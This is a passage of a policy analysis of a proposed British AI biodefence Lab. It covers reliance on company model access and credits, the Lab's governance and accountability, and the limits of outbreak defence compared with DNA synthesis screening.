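Access could also end for other reasons. OpenAI's action plan allows the company to "narrow or revoke" access as circumstances change. This is a sensible safeguard for a powerful biology model, but a laboratory would need to know that its tools will keep working during an outbreak. The American government has already once asked companies to stop sharing new models with AISI. When ministers announced the Lab, Kanishka Narayan said that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas", but the Lab's two largest corporate supporters are American.

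There are reasonable replies. AISI and the Lab are separate organisations, so the people who test a model need not be the ones who rely on it. The Lab will also have several suppliers, including a British one. And defenders have little choice but to use the best models, because attackers may use them too.

The Lab could reduce the risk by keeping a capable open-weight model on its own computers as a backup. One candidate is Kimi K3, which did well on one of the tools in AISI's October study. No company could withdraw the Lab's copy, and this also makes open-weight models hard to regulate.

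### Credits compared with cash

Model credits let the Lab use a company's AI without paying. They can't be used to pay biologists, buy freezers or run clinical trials, which determine how quickly most of the chain moves. Supplying £100 million of credits also costs a company less than £100 million if it charges more for its models than they cost to run.

The credits are worth their full price only if the Lab uses them all. If it had 100 staff and received £200 million of credits over five years, for example, it would have to use £40 million a year, or £400,000 per employee. A team running thousands of AI agents might use that much, but one that spends much of its time waiting for experiments to finish might not.

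Some of OpenAI's help may also have been available anyway. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of GPT-Rosalind, its model for life sciences research, to projects that strengthen defences against disease. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* invites qualified applicants from any country, so British scientists could have applied without the Lab, although probably not for support on this scale.

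Access to restricted models could be worth more than the credits. Ordinary versions often refuse work on sensitive biology, as Claude Fable 5 did in the October study. Scientists working on vaccines would run into such refusals constantly. The companies can offer vetted users models with fewer restrictions, which nobody else can buy. (OpenAI still excludes some work, including dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which can make pathogens more harmful.)

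Gifts of this kind are becoming common. Stan reports that the AI chipmaker Nvidia pledged earlier in October to give $250 million of computing power for British AI safety research. The government could make such gifts more useful by asking for credits that don't expire and that UKHSA and Dstl can share.

### Who answers for the Lab

AISI is part of the Cabinet Office, so a minister answers for it in Parliament. The government has compared the Lab to AISI, but an independent non-profit would be further from ministers' control. The Cabinet Office has not explained who will appoint the Lab's board, which minister will answer for its results or whether freedom of information law will cover it.

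The government wants the Lab to be independent so that it can recruit and make decisions quickly. That is a good reason, especially because AI companies pay so well. But the Lab will handle sensitive biological information and powerful models, and ministers intend it to accept money from philanthropists and help from companies. Donors could influence what it studies even if nobody behaves improperly.

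Parliament considered a similar problem in 2022, when it passed the Act creating the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds risky science. The Act exempted the agency from freedom of information requests but still required public auditors to examine its accounts. Ministers could get similar checks on the Lab without an Act by making the £100 million conditional on audited accounts, a public register of donors and an annual report on results.

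Those results need to cover outcomes, because the number of models trained or papers published would measure only the Lab's activity. A more informative test would hide signs of a simulated outbreak in surveillance data and measure whether the Lab's tools found them sooner than UKHSA's existing methods, and how many false alarms the tools raised.

### Whether defence can replace prevention

Spending on biological defence has some advantages over regulation. It protects people from natural outbreaks and accidents as well as attacks, so it would be worthwhile even if AI added little risk. It also works whichever AI model an attacker uses and wherever the attacker lives, while a British law would not cover most of the world's developers. Good defences might deter a state that expected its attack to fail, though they would probably do less to discourage someone who just wanted to kill people.

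But defence starts after an outbreak or attack has begun. The first patients fall ill before anyone detects the virus, and more die while researchers test a vaccine. This approach works less well against toxins, because they don't spread from person to person and most of the harm may be done before anyone raises the alarm. The Lab also has to decide in advance which pathogens to prepare for, so attackers can choose one for which no countermeasure exists.

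Advocates of more spending generally want prevention as well. *A New National Purpose*, a policy paper on biosecurity and growth, calls for the laboratories needed to respond quickly to new threats and for monitoring for new pathogens at airports, but also for strong safeguards on DNA synthesis. OpenAI's action plan also includes better synthesis screening among its proposed defences.

The Lab could contribute to prevention by developing tools that screen DNA orders by what a sequence might do, including newly designed sequences, and giving them to British suppliers. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first organisations in OpenAI's programme, is testing GPT-Rosalind for this kind of screening. Under the present guidance, however, a supplier could decline to use the Lab's tools.

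In October, ministers committed £165 million to biological defence while still deciding whether to make DNA screening compulsory, even though screening is cheap and many suppliers already do it. Ministers find it easier to fund laboratories than to regulate an industry because few people object to the funding.
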